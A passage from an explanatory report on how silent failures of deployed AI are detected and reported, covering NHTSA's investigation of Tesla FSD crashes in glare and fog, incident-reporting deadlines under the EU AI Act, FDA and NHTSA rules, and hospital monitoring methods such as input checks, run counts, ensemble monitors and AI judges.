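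| Driver brakes this long after the alert | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 0.6 seconds | Stops just in time |
| 1 second | 48 km/h |
| 1.5 seconds | 74 km/h |
| 2 seconds | 92 km/h |
| 2.5 seconds or more | 108 km/h |

A driver already watching the road might see the stopped car without an alert and perhaps steer around it, but a hurried driver can make mistakes. In 2013, Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with less time reacted faster but generally worse.

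Even if the monitor detected the glare in 0.5 seconds instead of 2, the driver would have only about 2.1 seconds to start braking, which is less than the average takeover time. A lower speed would help more. At 82 km/h, a driver who takes 2.7 seconds to react can just stop in time, even with the slower monitor. Braking automatically, without waiting for the driver, would help most. If the car brakes hard as soon as it detects the glare, it stops with 34 meters to spare.

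Automatic braking can also be dangerous, since a car that brakes hard on a clear motorway because of a false alarm may be hit from behind. A gentler fallback would be to slow down as visibility falls, before the camera is completely blind. False alarms would then delay the car but be less dangerous.

### Nine Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

The best-documented real case is an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. FSD is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates but requires constant driver supervision. It relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to move away from combining cameras with radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough.

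On November 28, 2023, a Tesla Model Y with FSD engaged killed a 71-year-old woman on a highway in Arizona. *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that she had left her car to help direct traffic in sun glare after an earlier accident. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, seven months later, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. These dates come from NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first phase of the agency's investigation. It doesn't say when Tesla first learned of the crash or whether the report prompted the update.

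| Date | Event | Days since the fatal crash |
|---|---|---|
| June 27, 2024 | Tesla reports the crash | 212 |
| June 28, 2024 | Tesla starts work on an update | 213 |
| October 17, 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation | 324 |
| March 18, 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis | 841 |
| July 2, 2026 | NHTSA asks about each warning interval | 947 |

NHTSA opened the preliminary evaluation, which covered about 2.4 million vehicles, after identifying four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. By March 2026 the count had risen to nine, including one fatal crash and another with an injury. The engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles. According to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, NHTSA must complete this analysis before it can seek a recall.

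In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which the system missed the problem or warned too late for the driver to react. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. For a driver who trusted FSD, the failure was silent until the last moment, because the car kept driving normally towards something it had not registered.

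Tesla told NHTSA that its update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Affecting a crash does not necessarily mean preventing it, and even by Tesla's own analysis, the update would have made no difference to the other six. In its opening document for the engineering analysis, published on the same day under the same title, NHTSA expressed concern about the system both as first released and as later updated. NHTSA didn't yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

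Nine is probably a minimum. Tesla said that limitations in its data and labeling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting in some periods. A company that can't reliably identify the crashes in which its system was driving lacks the labels it needs to measure how often the system fails.

The nine crashes also can't show how often the alerts come too late. NHTSA started from crashes, so its list leaves out every drive on which the system detected the glare and the driver took over in time, as well as near misses in which a driver braked without any warning. Estimating a rate would also require knowing how far these cars had driven in poor visibility.

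### The intervals NHTSA asked for

In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) put 24 numbered requests to Tesla. Request 7 divides the time before a handover in much the same way as the example above. For each condition in which FSD is meant to hand control back to the driver, Tesla has to give the time

- from when an obstruction first comes into view until the system recognizes the poor visibility,
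- from that recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage,
- from the first detection until any alert to the driver,
- from the alert until the system disengages.

In the example, the first interval was 2 seconds and the third was 0.5 seconds. NHTSA also asks whether the car brakes, slows or steers before it disengages, which would show how much of the response depends on the driver. It separately asks which conditions the system can't recognize at all. In those conditions, there is no interval to measure, and the driver gets no warning however fast the other steps are.

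For each crash, Tesla has to state the time between the last visibility alert and the impact. The letter covers any crash in which FSD was engaged at any point in the preceding 15 seconds, so Tesla can't exclude a crash just because the system handed over control a second before impact, when the driver could no longer do much.

Several other requests concern the trade-off between missed warnings and false ones. NHTSA asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases. It also asks how many images of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test two components named Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. Both seem to be trained classifiers, so the monitor can have the same problem as the model it checks. If dusty roads were also rare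 in the monitor's training data, it may fail to recognize dust.

In 2024, Tesla changed the color of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made the change, what studies it did of the effect on drivers, and what research it has on how quickly drivers react when they have to intervene. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as alarm fatigue from false alerts. But drivers in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed took over faster when a request included a sound, so removing the chime could delay drivers when glare leaves them little time to react.

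The most discussed request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system, and asks for the tests and internal messages behind it. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the title that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting hazards that cameras miss. That may be right, but the title is weak evidence for it, and the document's contents aren't public.

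### Tesla's position

Tesla maintains that the driver is responsible. It argues that it has repeatedly told drivers the system can't drive by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times, according to FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, a news story about a separate FSD investigation. On this view, a late alert matters less, because an attentive driver would already have noticed the fog.

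The argument has some merit because fog and glare are usually as visible to the driver as to the camera, which isn't true of a laboratory fault in a hospital. But a driver can't see how badly glare has affected the software and may assume it still detects the car ahead. In its July letter, NHTSA suggests that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for intervening.

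Tesla's public statements have also made constant attention seem less necessary. The July letter lists 15 examples, including posts in which its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that FSD "can operate in all conditions" and that an update would "substantially reduce the need for driver attention". In 2025, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, had already asked Tesla how such statements fitted with its manuals, which tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive. Topka was also concerned about a function that appeared to encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD.

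Musk has argued that ordinary radar makes the system less safe. In private messages that Electrek published, he accepted that cameras combined with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed when Tesla made the decision. Electrek's reporter disputed this. There is a trade-off between the sensors, because a radar that mistakes a bridge for an obstacle can make a car brake unnecessarily, while a camera blinded by the sun can make it fail to brake. Tesla has since said that it solved the glare problem with "direct photon counting", a way of processing the camera's signal that it described on an earnings call in April 2025. The July letter asks for test results and a list of the cars that have this capability.

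Outsiders can't check most of Tesla's answers. NHTSA sent its first questions in November 2024, in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). The following month, in *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked parts of its reply secret permanently, arguing that publication would help competitors and could let hostile people damage its brand. A reply in the summer of 2025 was entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla made similar requests for its data on 22 reported incidents in *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) and on 8 in *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026). The intervals that would show whether drivers had enough time may therefore never become public.

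Tesla had until August 12, 2026, to answer the July letter, with penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. A few days before then, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 answers, including those on "Radar Saves Us", false detections and the individual crashes. The warning intervals were still due on August 12.

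As of early December 2026, NHTSA had not established a defect, and the investigation had not led to a recall. IT之家 reports that NHTSA's previous engineering analysis of Tesla led to two recalls, which Tesla carried out through software updates. In June 2026, Tesla settled the lawsuit over the Arizona death on undisclosed terms.

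## How failures reach manufacturers and regulators

Tesla took seven months to report the Arizona death to NHTSA, although a fatal collision is hard to overlook. A hospital whose model has started to miss patients may report nothing, because nobody there suspects the model. If a laboratory update caused the failure, other hospitals with the same model may be about to install it too.

Before those hospitals can get a warning, a nurse or doctor has to suspect that the model contributed to a patient's injury. The hospital then has to tell the manufacturer, which has to investigate and inform the regulator, and somebody has to alert the other customers. Reports can get lost at any of these steps.

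### How a large failure becomes a few reports

In the 45 days between the laboratory update and the repair, the hospital's model makes 2,700 serious errors instead of the usual 900. If 2% of these errors lead to a serious injury, there are 54 injuries instead of 18. If clinicians suspect the model in one in ten of these injuries, and the hospital passes on half of those suspicions, the manufacturer receives on average 2.7 reports instead of 0.9.

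Two or three reports in six weeks of very ill patients whom the model missed would hardly alarm anyone, because the model also misses such patients when it works normally. If 20 hospitals had the same fault at the same time, the manufacturer would receive about 54 reports instead of 18, and the increase would be much clearer.

The manufacturer may also conclude that its product isn't at fault, because the model has not changed and responds to a lactate value of zero as it always did. The laboratory's supplier may not know that any model depends on its blanks. Both companies could close the case without warning other hospitals.

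Even when a report reaches the regulator, it may include too little detail about the AI. In 2024, Jessica Handley and colleagues published a review of 429 safety reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received about AI devices. They judged that AI might have contributed to 108 of the events (25%). Another 148 reports (34%) didn't contain enough information to tell.

### Deadlines start when somebody knows

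The EU's AI Act distinguishes between the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and the deployer, such as a hospital that uses it. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the authorities. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report the incident as soon as it has established a causal link to the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after either of them becomes aware of the incident.

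Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) repeats the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" certain harms, including death, serious harm to health and infringements of fundamental rights. The word "indirectly" matters in hospitals, where a low score harms a patient only through what staff then fail to do. But *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, a 2024 analysis, identifies applying the threshold uniformly as a key difficulty.

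The table compares the AI Act's deadlines with those for medical devices and for driving automation in the United States.

| Rule | Event | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, providers | Serious incident | 15 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| FDA, manufacturers | Death, serious injury, or malfunction that could cause one if it happened again | 30 days |
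| | Event that requires urgent action to protect the public | 5 working days |
| FDA, hospitals | Death or serious injury | 10 working days |
| NHTSA, car and software companies | Serious crash with automation in use | 5 days |

All of these deadlines run from knowledge of the event, so a short deadline does little to shorten a silent failure. In the hospital example, staff accept the alarm on day 31. If they also first connect the model with an injury that day, a provider with a 15-day deadline can wait until day 46 to report, one day after the repair. If nobody makes the connection, the reporting period never begins.

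NHTSA's rule depends less on suspicion than the others do. Its Standing General Order, as amended in June 2025, covers crashes in which driving automation was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, whether or not anyone believes the software caused them. For driver assistance, companies must report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist.

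A hospital could borrow this idea by automatically recording every unexpected transfer to intensive care that followed a low score. Such transfers are much more common than serious crashes, so counting them would make more sense than filing a report on each. The hospital could then compare the rate with earlier months, as long as its transfer policy stayed the same.

A rule requiring companies to report crashes works only if they find out about them. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's crash reports because many had arrived several months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

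Once a report arrives, the AI Act gives the authority seven days to take appropriate measures. The provider must investigate without delay, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This protects the evidence and needn't delay a repair for long, since Article 73 allows the provider to send an incomplete report first. Article 73 doesn't require anyone to warn other hospitals, though Article 20 requires a provider to inform deployers, where applicable, when it corrects a system that breaks the rules. That duty may not help other hospitals if the provider decides that the fault lies in one hospital's laboratory software.

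### What the EU has postponed

Few of these European duties have any practical effect yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists directly, such as emergency patient triage, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers cited delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

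The regulation doesn't list Articles 72 and 73 among the postponed provisions. But both apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are postponed. In practice, the duties to monitor and report therefore probably begin on the new dates.

Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers other units of the same type and model, including any that a hospital buys later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

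This exemption is poorly suited to silent failure. Distribution shift can ruin a model's performance even if its design hasn't changed, and an older model's inputs have had more time to drift from its training data. A private hospital could buy a model in 2027, keep it for ten years and never come under these rules, while a company that significantly redesigned the model to deal with drift would have to comply in full.

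For AI that is itself a medical device, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights. Manufacturers report injuries under the older Medical Devices Regulation, which has similar deadlines of 15, 10 and 2 days. It also requires them to report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of a device's benefits and risks. This requirement is better suited to silent failures because it concerns a rate instead of a single event, but it still depends on users recognizing the incidents so that manufacturers can count them.

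Cars come under separate approval laws, and Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act don't apply to them directly. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks have a separate duty to report incidents to the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

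Official guidance for companies on serious incidents is also late. The Act required it by August 2, 2025, but the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) presented a draft for consultation on September 26, nearly eight weeks later.

### The FDA and changes agreed in advance

The FDA reviews many AI devices before they go on sale, but it does not generally require manufacturers to keep measuring the devices' accuracy afterwards. It can order surveillance of particular devices, and in September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure AI performance in everyday use. Some hospital models, including many that hospitals build for themselves, never go through FDA review.

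In *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies of AI governance relevant to US hospitals. They found that continuous surveillance was underused and that devices sometimes performed differently in practice than in pre-approval tests. Several federal agencies each oversee part of the field, but none is responsible for a system from approval through years of use.

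The FDA has done more to speed up repairs. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes which changes it may make to a model and which tests the new version must pass. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. Suppose a hospital's model needs retraining because of a new treatment guideline, and it makes 40 excess errors a day until it is updated. If an ordinary review would take 90 days, the plan would prevent 3,600 errors.

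The plan helps only after someone has detected the failure. FDA guidance leaves the choice of measurements and limits to manufacturers. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) built software that applies such limits automatically. It determines whether a retrained model can go into use and separately raises an alarm if the version already in use seems at risk.

The software was tested on public sepsis data over 11 rounds of training, some of them deliberately spoiled. The first model's sensitivity, 72.3%, became the fixed reference for all later versions. In one round, data from another hospital lowered sensitivity to 70.2%. That was above the absolute minimum of 66%, but the drop of 2.1 points exceeded the permitted 1.5, so the software referred the model to clinicians.

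The fixed reference prevents small losses from adding up. If each version only had to come within 1.5 points of the one before, ten updates could lower sensitivity by 15 points without breaking the rule.

In the last round, Afdideh and colleagues corrupted a large batch of training data. Sensitivity fell to 42.8%, and the software rejected the model. AUROC fell only from 0.919 to 0.912, so a plan that tested only AUROC could have accepted the model.

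In these rounds, the rules worked as intended on failures their designers had created. Afdideh and colleagues also tested the drift detector on a real difference between two hospitals. With batches of 500 patients, it detected the difference every time and raised no false alarms. But the detector monitors only inputs, so it can miss concept drift, and two hospitals may differ more than one hospital does from year to year.

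### Few reports and early recalls

The FDA's public database received 943 adverse-event reports about 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023, according to a study by Babic and colleagues that Afdideh and colleagues cite. That is little more than one report per device over 14 years, although many of the devices were on sale for only part of that time. By June 2026, the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 AI devices.

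The small number of reports could mean that the devices are safe, that people don't report harm, or that they don't recognize it. Researchers can't use the database to tell which explanation is right because it doesn't record how often each device was used or how many of its errors went unnoticed. Babic and colleagues argue that the database is unsuitable for detecting drift in any case, since covariate shift and concept drift "do not constitute an adverse event".

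Drift is not reportable in itself, but an injury it causes is. A manufacturer might also have to report a malfunction if it knew its model no longer met its specifications and the fault could seriously injure someone. The evidence is most likely to appear at the hospital, but FDA rules don't require hospitals to report malfunctions that haven't hurt anyone.

In 2025, Branden Lee and colleagues published a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized. Sixty of them (6%) had been recalled, 182 times in total, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization.

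Such early recalls suggest that many of the faults were present from the start or became obvious soon after. Slow degradation would be more likely to appear later, if it led to a recall at all. The devices in the study had also been on sale for different lengths of time, so there had been little time for late recalls of the recent ones.

Many hospitals report checking their predictive AI themselves. In a 2024 national survey, which Wei Chang and colleagues analyzed for the federal health-technology office, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI connected to their health records. Of those, 79% (about 56% of all hospitals) said they evaluated or monitored it after installation.

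The hospitals reported these answers themselves. A yes could mean anything from a daily check of outcomes to one review after installation, so it doesn't show that the hospital could detect a rise in errors quickly enough to be useful. Small, rural and independent hospitals were also less likely to use predictive AI, so the survey contains less evidence about how they would monitor it.

### Pooling the evidence

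Hospitals that use the same model can find a shared fault sooner if they pool their labeled cases. By the first-order formula given earlier, a small hospital that labels 5 cases a day needs 228 days to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8%. Ten such hospitals together would need 23 days if the fault affected all of them at once.

Hospitals wouldn't have to share patient records, because a CUSUM score is calculated only from whether each answer was right or wrong. Each hospital could send two numbers a day, the cases it checked and the errors it found, and this would delay detection very little.

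Pooling can also hide a local fault. If only one of the ten hospitals has installed the faulty laboratory update, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 5.3%. By the same formula, the pooled monitor would need about 99,000 cases to detect the rise, which would take more than five years. The affected hospital would find the fault much sooner using only its own cases. A shared service therefore needs a separate score for each hospital as well as a joint one.

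Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested whether a federated monitoring service is practical in the British health service. They installed monitoring software at two large NHS trusts and ran 898 old chest X-rays at one and 564 at the other through two commercial AI products. The images stayed at each site, and only summary results went to a central dashboard, on average 20 seconds after an image entered the system. Some of the team work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

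The software looked for unusual images and for changes in how often the AI reported each finding and how often human readers accepted the AI's results, but it didn't measure errors.

At the first trust, the method flagged 78 of the 898 images, mostly for real problems such as poor positioning. But it set its threshold slightly above the level that 90% of the images fell below, so it was bound to flag a little under 10% of them. The number of flags is therefore almost useless for judging whether the images were unusual as a group.

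The second check used CUSUM scores, adjusted for patients' age and sex, to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that the AI would report each finding. It raised four alarms across the two products. Each score had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the team didn't correct for the number of scores. If the products covered 40 findings between them, each with one score for increases and one for decreases, about four false alarms would be expected.

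The third check gave different results at the two trusts. Four readers at each trust judged 180 X-rays each over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed at about 72% at the first trust, but at the second the fitted model estimated a rise from about 70% to 83%. The readers at the second trust were less experienced and fitted the work around their clinical duties. They may have started to accept the AI's answers too readily, or they may have learned when it was right. The study had no correct answers to compare with theirs, so it can't show which happened. No single reader's change was large enough to trigger an alarm.

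The monitoring system also deleted the raw data from its first two checks after 30 days, and the team was too late to collect the second trust's data. In the hospital example, staff accept the alarm on day 31, when such a system would already have deleted the records from day 0. The AI Act will require deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, which would cover that case but not a failure that goes unnoticed for a year.

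FAMOS shows that two hospitals can run the same monitoring without exchanging images. It doesn't show that the monitoring would detect a harmful failure, because the X-rays were old, the team didn't introduce any faults, and nobody had to act on an alarm. The team didn't study costs either.

### Should continuous monitoring be compulsory?

The argument for a legal duty to monitor models is that incident reports can't replace measuring their performance. If clinicians don't suspect a model, only someone who compares its predictions with outcomes will find the failure. Hospitals and manufacturers also have reasons not to monitor, since it costs money and may reveal a problem they would then have to fix.

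The AI Act places the main duty on the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers must "actively and systematically" collect and analyze data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. This is sensible because one provider can serve hundreds of hospitals, and most small hospitals don't employ anyone who could build a monitor. But the outcomes are in the hospitals' records, and Article 72 refers only to data that deployers "may" provide. Without those outcomes, a provider can monitor inputs and scores but can't measure accuracy.

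Article 72 also doesn't specify how large a failure the provider must be able to detect, or how quickly. The Act originally called for a binding template for monitoring plans. The Digital Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027, to give providers more flexibility. That makes it easier to adapt a plan to a particular system, but also easier to write one that satisfies the law but would detect few failures.

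Monitoring risks producing paperwork without detecting failures, because experts haven't settled on good methods. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers and found that best practices and validated methods were still at an early stage. Practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance, and there was no settled answer on who should monitor a system or how often. Rao and colleagues also list poor sharing of incident information among the main obstacles, so one operator's experience may not help others.

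Monitoring a model can take a small hospital a lot of expert time for little benefit. If an expert needs ten minutes to label a case, labeling five cases a day takes about 300 hours a year for a single model. At that rate, the hospital would still need 228 days to detect a rise in errors from 5% to 8%, so it could file a satisfactory monitoring report every quarter and miss the failure in the first two.

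A better rule would set a detection goal and let hospitals meet it together. Detecting the same rise within 60 days requires labeling 19 cases a day. One small hospital would struggle to do that, but four could manage it by labeling five cases a day each, if the fault affected them all. The provider could run the shared monitor and pay for the labeling, while hospitals would have to supply the outcomes. Each hospital would still need cheap checks of its own data feeds to find local faults.

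## Engineering practices that shorten the delay

Hospitals can shorten every stage of the monitoring lag, but most of the methods take staff time. A hospital can decide which ones it needs by setting how much harm it will tolerate, then working out how long a failure can last before it exceeds that limit.

### From tolerable harm to a permitted lag

Rearranging the formula for excess errors gives the permitted lag:

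permitted lag = tolerated excess errors / (decisions per day × rise in error rate)

Suppose the hospital's managers will tolerate 200 excess errors from any one failure. The laboratory update causes 40 a day, so the whole lag can last at most 200/40 = 5 days. The labels alone take 14 days to arrive, and by then the update has caused 560 excess errors. Better statistics or a faster response can't make up for that, so the hospital needs an alarm that doesn't depend on those labels.

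The five days end when the harm stops, which can be long before the repair is finished. Correcting the laboratory feed may take two weeks, but the hospital can switch the model off on the first day if its nurses manage well without it.

Exposing fewer patients to a change also lengthens the permitted lag. If the laboratory update first applies to a tenth of cases, it causes 4 excess errors a day and the permitted lag is 50 days. The original 45-day lag would then be acceptable, with 180 excess errors. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running reliable software, applies the same reasoning. If a faulty version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, the overall failure rate is 1%. Limiting exposure works only for changes that somebody can introduce gradually, so it doesn't help with shifts such as a pandemic.

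The limit also depends on how bad a failure the managers have in mind. It would be two and a half days if the error rate rose by four percentage points instead of two, and 20 days if it rose by half a point.

### Checks on inputs and run counts

The easiest way to avoid waiting for labels is to check each input before the model uses it. Software can confirm that required values are present, in the right format and units, and within a plausible range. A rule that lactate can't be zero would have caught the laboratory fault on day 0, with the first unfinished test.

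The check should also determine what happens next. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, recommends suspending a system when required inputs are unavailable. The failure is then no longer silent, because nurses can see that a score is missing.

Input checks miss concept drift and values that are wrong but plausible, such as a normal lactate result attached to the wrong patient. Checks that are too strict also add to alarm fatigue.

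Counting how often a model runs is simpler still. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice at Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group whose radiology team has put 17 of its own algorithms into use since 2019. Together, the algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week. The team began writing a monitoring plan for each algorithm only in spring 2024, more than four years after the first algorithm went into full use. Until then, radiologists were often the ones who reported missing results.

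Under the new system, a weekly email lists how often each algorithm ran, and control charts show unusual counts. The counts for two algorithms dropped to zero. One traces nerve pathways in brain scans. It stopped running because somebody had changed the text label on a type of MR image, and the software that distributes images no longer recognized those images. Support staff ran the algorithm by hand on request until engineers updated the software's rules. The other algorithm outlines the prostate for radiotherapy planning, and a change in the system's architecture had cut it off from its images. The team retired it because the department already had an alternative.

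These runs stopped instead of producing wrong answers. A radiologist waiting for a result can notice that it hasn't arrived, so this kind of failure is much easier to find than a rise in errors. An algorithm that kept running on unsuitable images would have had a normal count. Mayo still relies mainly on reviewers to find wrong outputs.

The counts are useful only if staff keep them separately for each algorithm. The two that stopped had averaged 29 and 32 runs a week, less than 1% of the total, while a single algorithm that measures body composition accounted for over 8,000. Daily counts would also show a stoppage sooner than weekly ones. If runs occur independently, an algorithm that runs about four times a day has no runs on about 2% of days, and two such days in a row are very unlikely. But three of Mayo's algorithms run only three or four times a week, and each would have a week without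 runs by chance one to three times a year.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists other records that can give similar clues: clusters of overrides, the number of IT tickets, unusual processing times and recent software updates. It recommends reviewing them on a fixed schedule and after any incident or system update. A review triggered by an update would have been especially useful in the hospital, because somebody there knew when the laboratory software would change.

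### Agreement among several models

A model can misclassify a scan that passes every input check. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes the Ensembled Monitoring Model, which Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) developed at Stanford to monitor products that look for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Hospitals usually can't see inside a commercial product, so the monitor uses only the product's yes-or-no answer.

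One monitor for a product that detects bleeds on scans uses five neural networks of different designs, trained on 18,370 public scans to do the same task as the product. For each new scan, the monitor's confidence in the product's answer is the share of networks that agree with it. If the product reports a bleed and at most two of the five agree, the radiologist has reason to look more closely. If the product reports no bleed, the monitor lowers its confidence only when all five disagree.

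Fang and colleagues tested the monitor on 2,919 scans with a product that the FDA had cleared:

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

The product was wrong on 35% of the scans where at least one of the five networks disagreed and on 9% of those where all five agreed. Agreement is therefore informative, but a 9% error rate is far from safe. Both rates would differ in ordinary use, because 45% of the test scans showed a bleed, compared with about 17% at the researchers' own hospital.

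The 138 unanimous mistakes are the most worrying. In 117 of them, the product and all five networks missed a bleed. Most of the 138 involved very subtle bleeds or features that closely resembled a bleed. A radiologist who sees full agreement may look less carefully at these scans, and Fang and colleagues warn that this false confidence could increase misdiagnoses.

The practical benefit was estimated on the assumption that radiologists would correct every mistake the monitor flagged. The gain is the relative increase in the accuracy of the product's reports, and the false alarms are unnecessary reviews of correct reports.

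| Share of scans with a bleed | Product reports a bleed: gain | False alarms | Product reports no bleed: gain | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The monitor is most useful for checking reported bleeds when bleeds are rare, and it helps much less with missed ones. When 30% of scans show a bleed, about 15 of every 100 "no bleed" reports are wrong, and a gain of 3.4% means correcting about 3 of those 15. A looser threshold would catch more missed bleeds but also raise more false alarms.

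The monitor needs no labels once it is in use, so it can warn a radiologist about a scan immediately. Fang and colleagues also suggest tracking the level of agreement over weeks to detect drift, but they tested only individual scans. A new scanner might cause the product and the five networks to make the same errors, so agreement would stay high while accuracy fell. In a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) add that performance differed by patients' gender, age and race. They want policymakers to consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring, since many hospitals couldn't build a system like this.

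### Faster labels and fixed test cases

Detecting failures that leave the inputs unchanged still requires labels, but the hospital could get some after two days instead of 14 by having experts review a random sample of decisions. By then, it is usually clear whether the patient deteriorated.

The sample of cases for expert review has to be random, because doctors who choose cases tend to pick the ones that already look suspicious. It also has to include patients the model did not flag, and the experts shouldn't see the model's score.

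Rare errors are hard to measure from a sample, however, and expert time is expensive. Reviewing 50 cases a day at ten minutes each takes more than eight hours. At that rate, detecting a rise in serious errors from 1% to 3% still takes 6 to 14 days, longer than the five-day limit.

Language models produce text much faster than experts can read it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) mentions a documentation system that drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. Developers therefore use AI judges, models that grade another model's output. A judge can grade an output within seconds, but it may have the same blind spots as the system it grades. The paper cites a test in which eight judge designs could barely tell a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. If a system began to leave out instructions such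 as when to seek emergency care, its grades might stay the same.

The judge can also change. In an audit of three commercial note-writing systems, rewording the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. An operator who saw only the grades might have thought the systems had become much worse. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend having the judge regrade a fixed set of clinician-labeled cases, to reveal changes in the judge, and having clinicians review fresh cases.

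Fixed cases also provide a fast test of the monitored model. The hospital could send 200 stored patient records through the live system every night and compare the scores with the previous night's. The model always gives the same score for the same inputs, so a single unexplained difference proves that something in the system has changed, without the need for labels or a statistical test.

The test reveals a fault only if the records pass through the part that is broken. If they enter after the laboratory feed, they will never contain the new zeros. To catch that fault, the hospital would need a test patient in the laboratory's own system, with a lactate test permanently in progress. Because the test patients stay the same, they also can't reveal a change in the real patients or in medical practice.

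A language model's answers vary from one run to the next. Suppose it passes 90% of 200 independent test cases and a fault lowers this to 87%. The difference between two runs has a standard error of about three points, so the drop would look like ordinary variation. After the bugs of 2025, Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that separate working systems from broken ones more reliably and would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Tests that run only before release couldn't have detected that the routing bug got worse on August 29, when the company changed how it distributed traffic.

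### Separate figures for important groups

Monitoring groups of cases separately shortens the wait for evidence when a failure affects only some cases. One of Mayo's algorithms outlines the arteries that supply the brain so that specialists can prepare three-dimensional images. The monthly rate at which it failed to produce any output rose through much of 2024, while a running average stayed below 5%.

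The specialists reported individual failures, but each looked different and nobody could see a pattern. At the annual review, Cook and colleagues compared failures by type of scanner and found that many came from new photon-counting CT scanners. These failures occurred because the scanners often produced very large images or very thin slices. The team stopped sending such images to the algorithm and started work on a new model.

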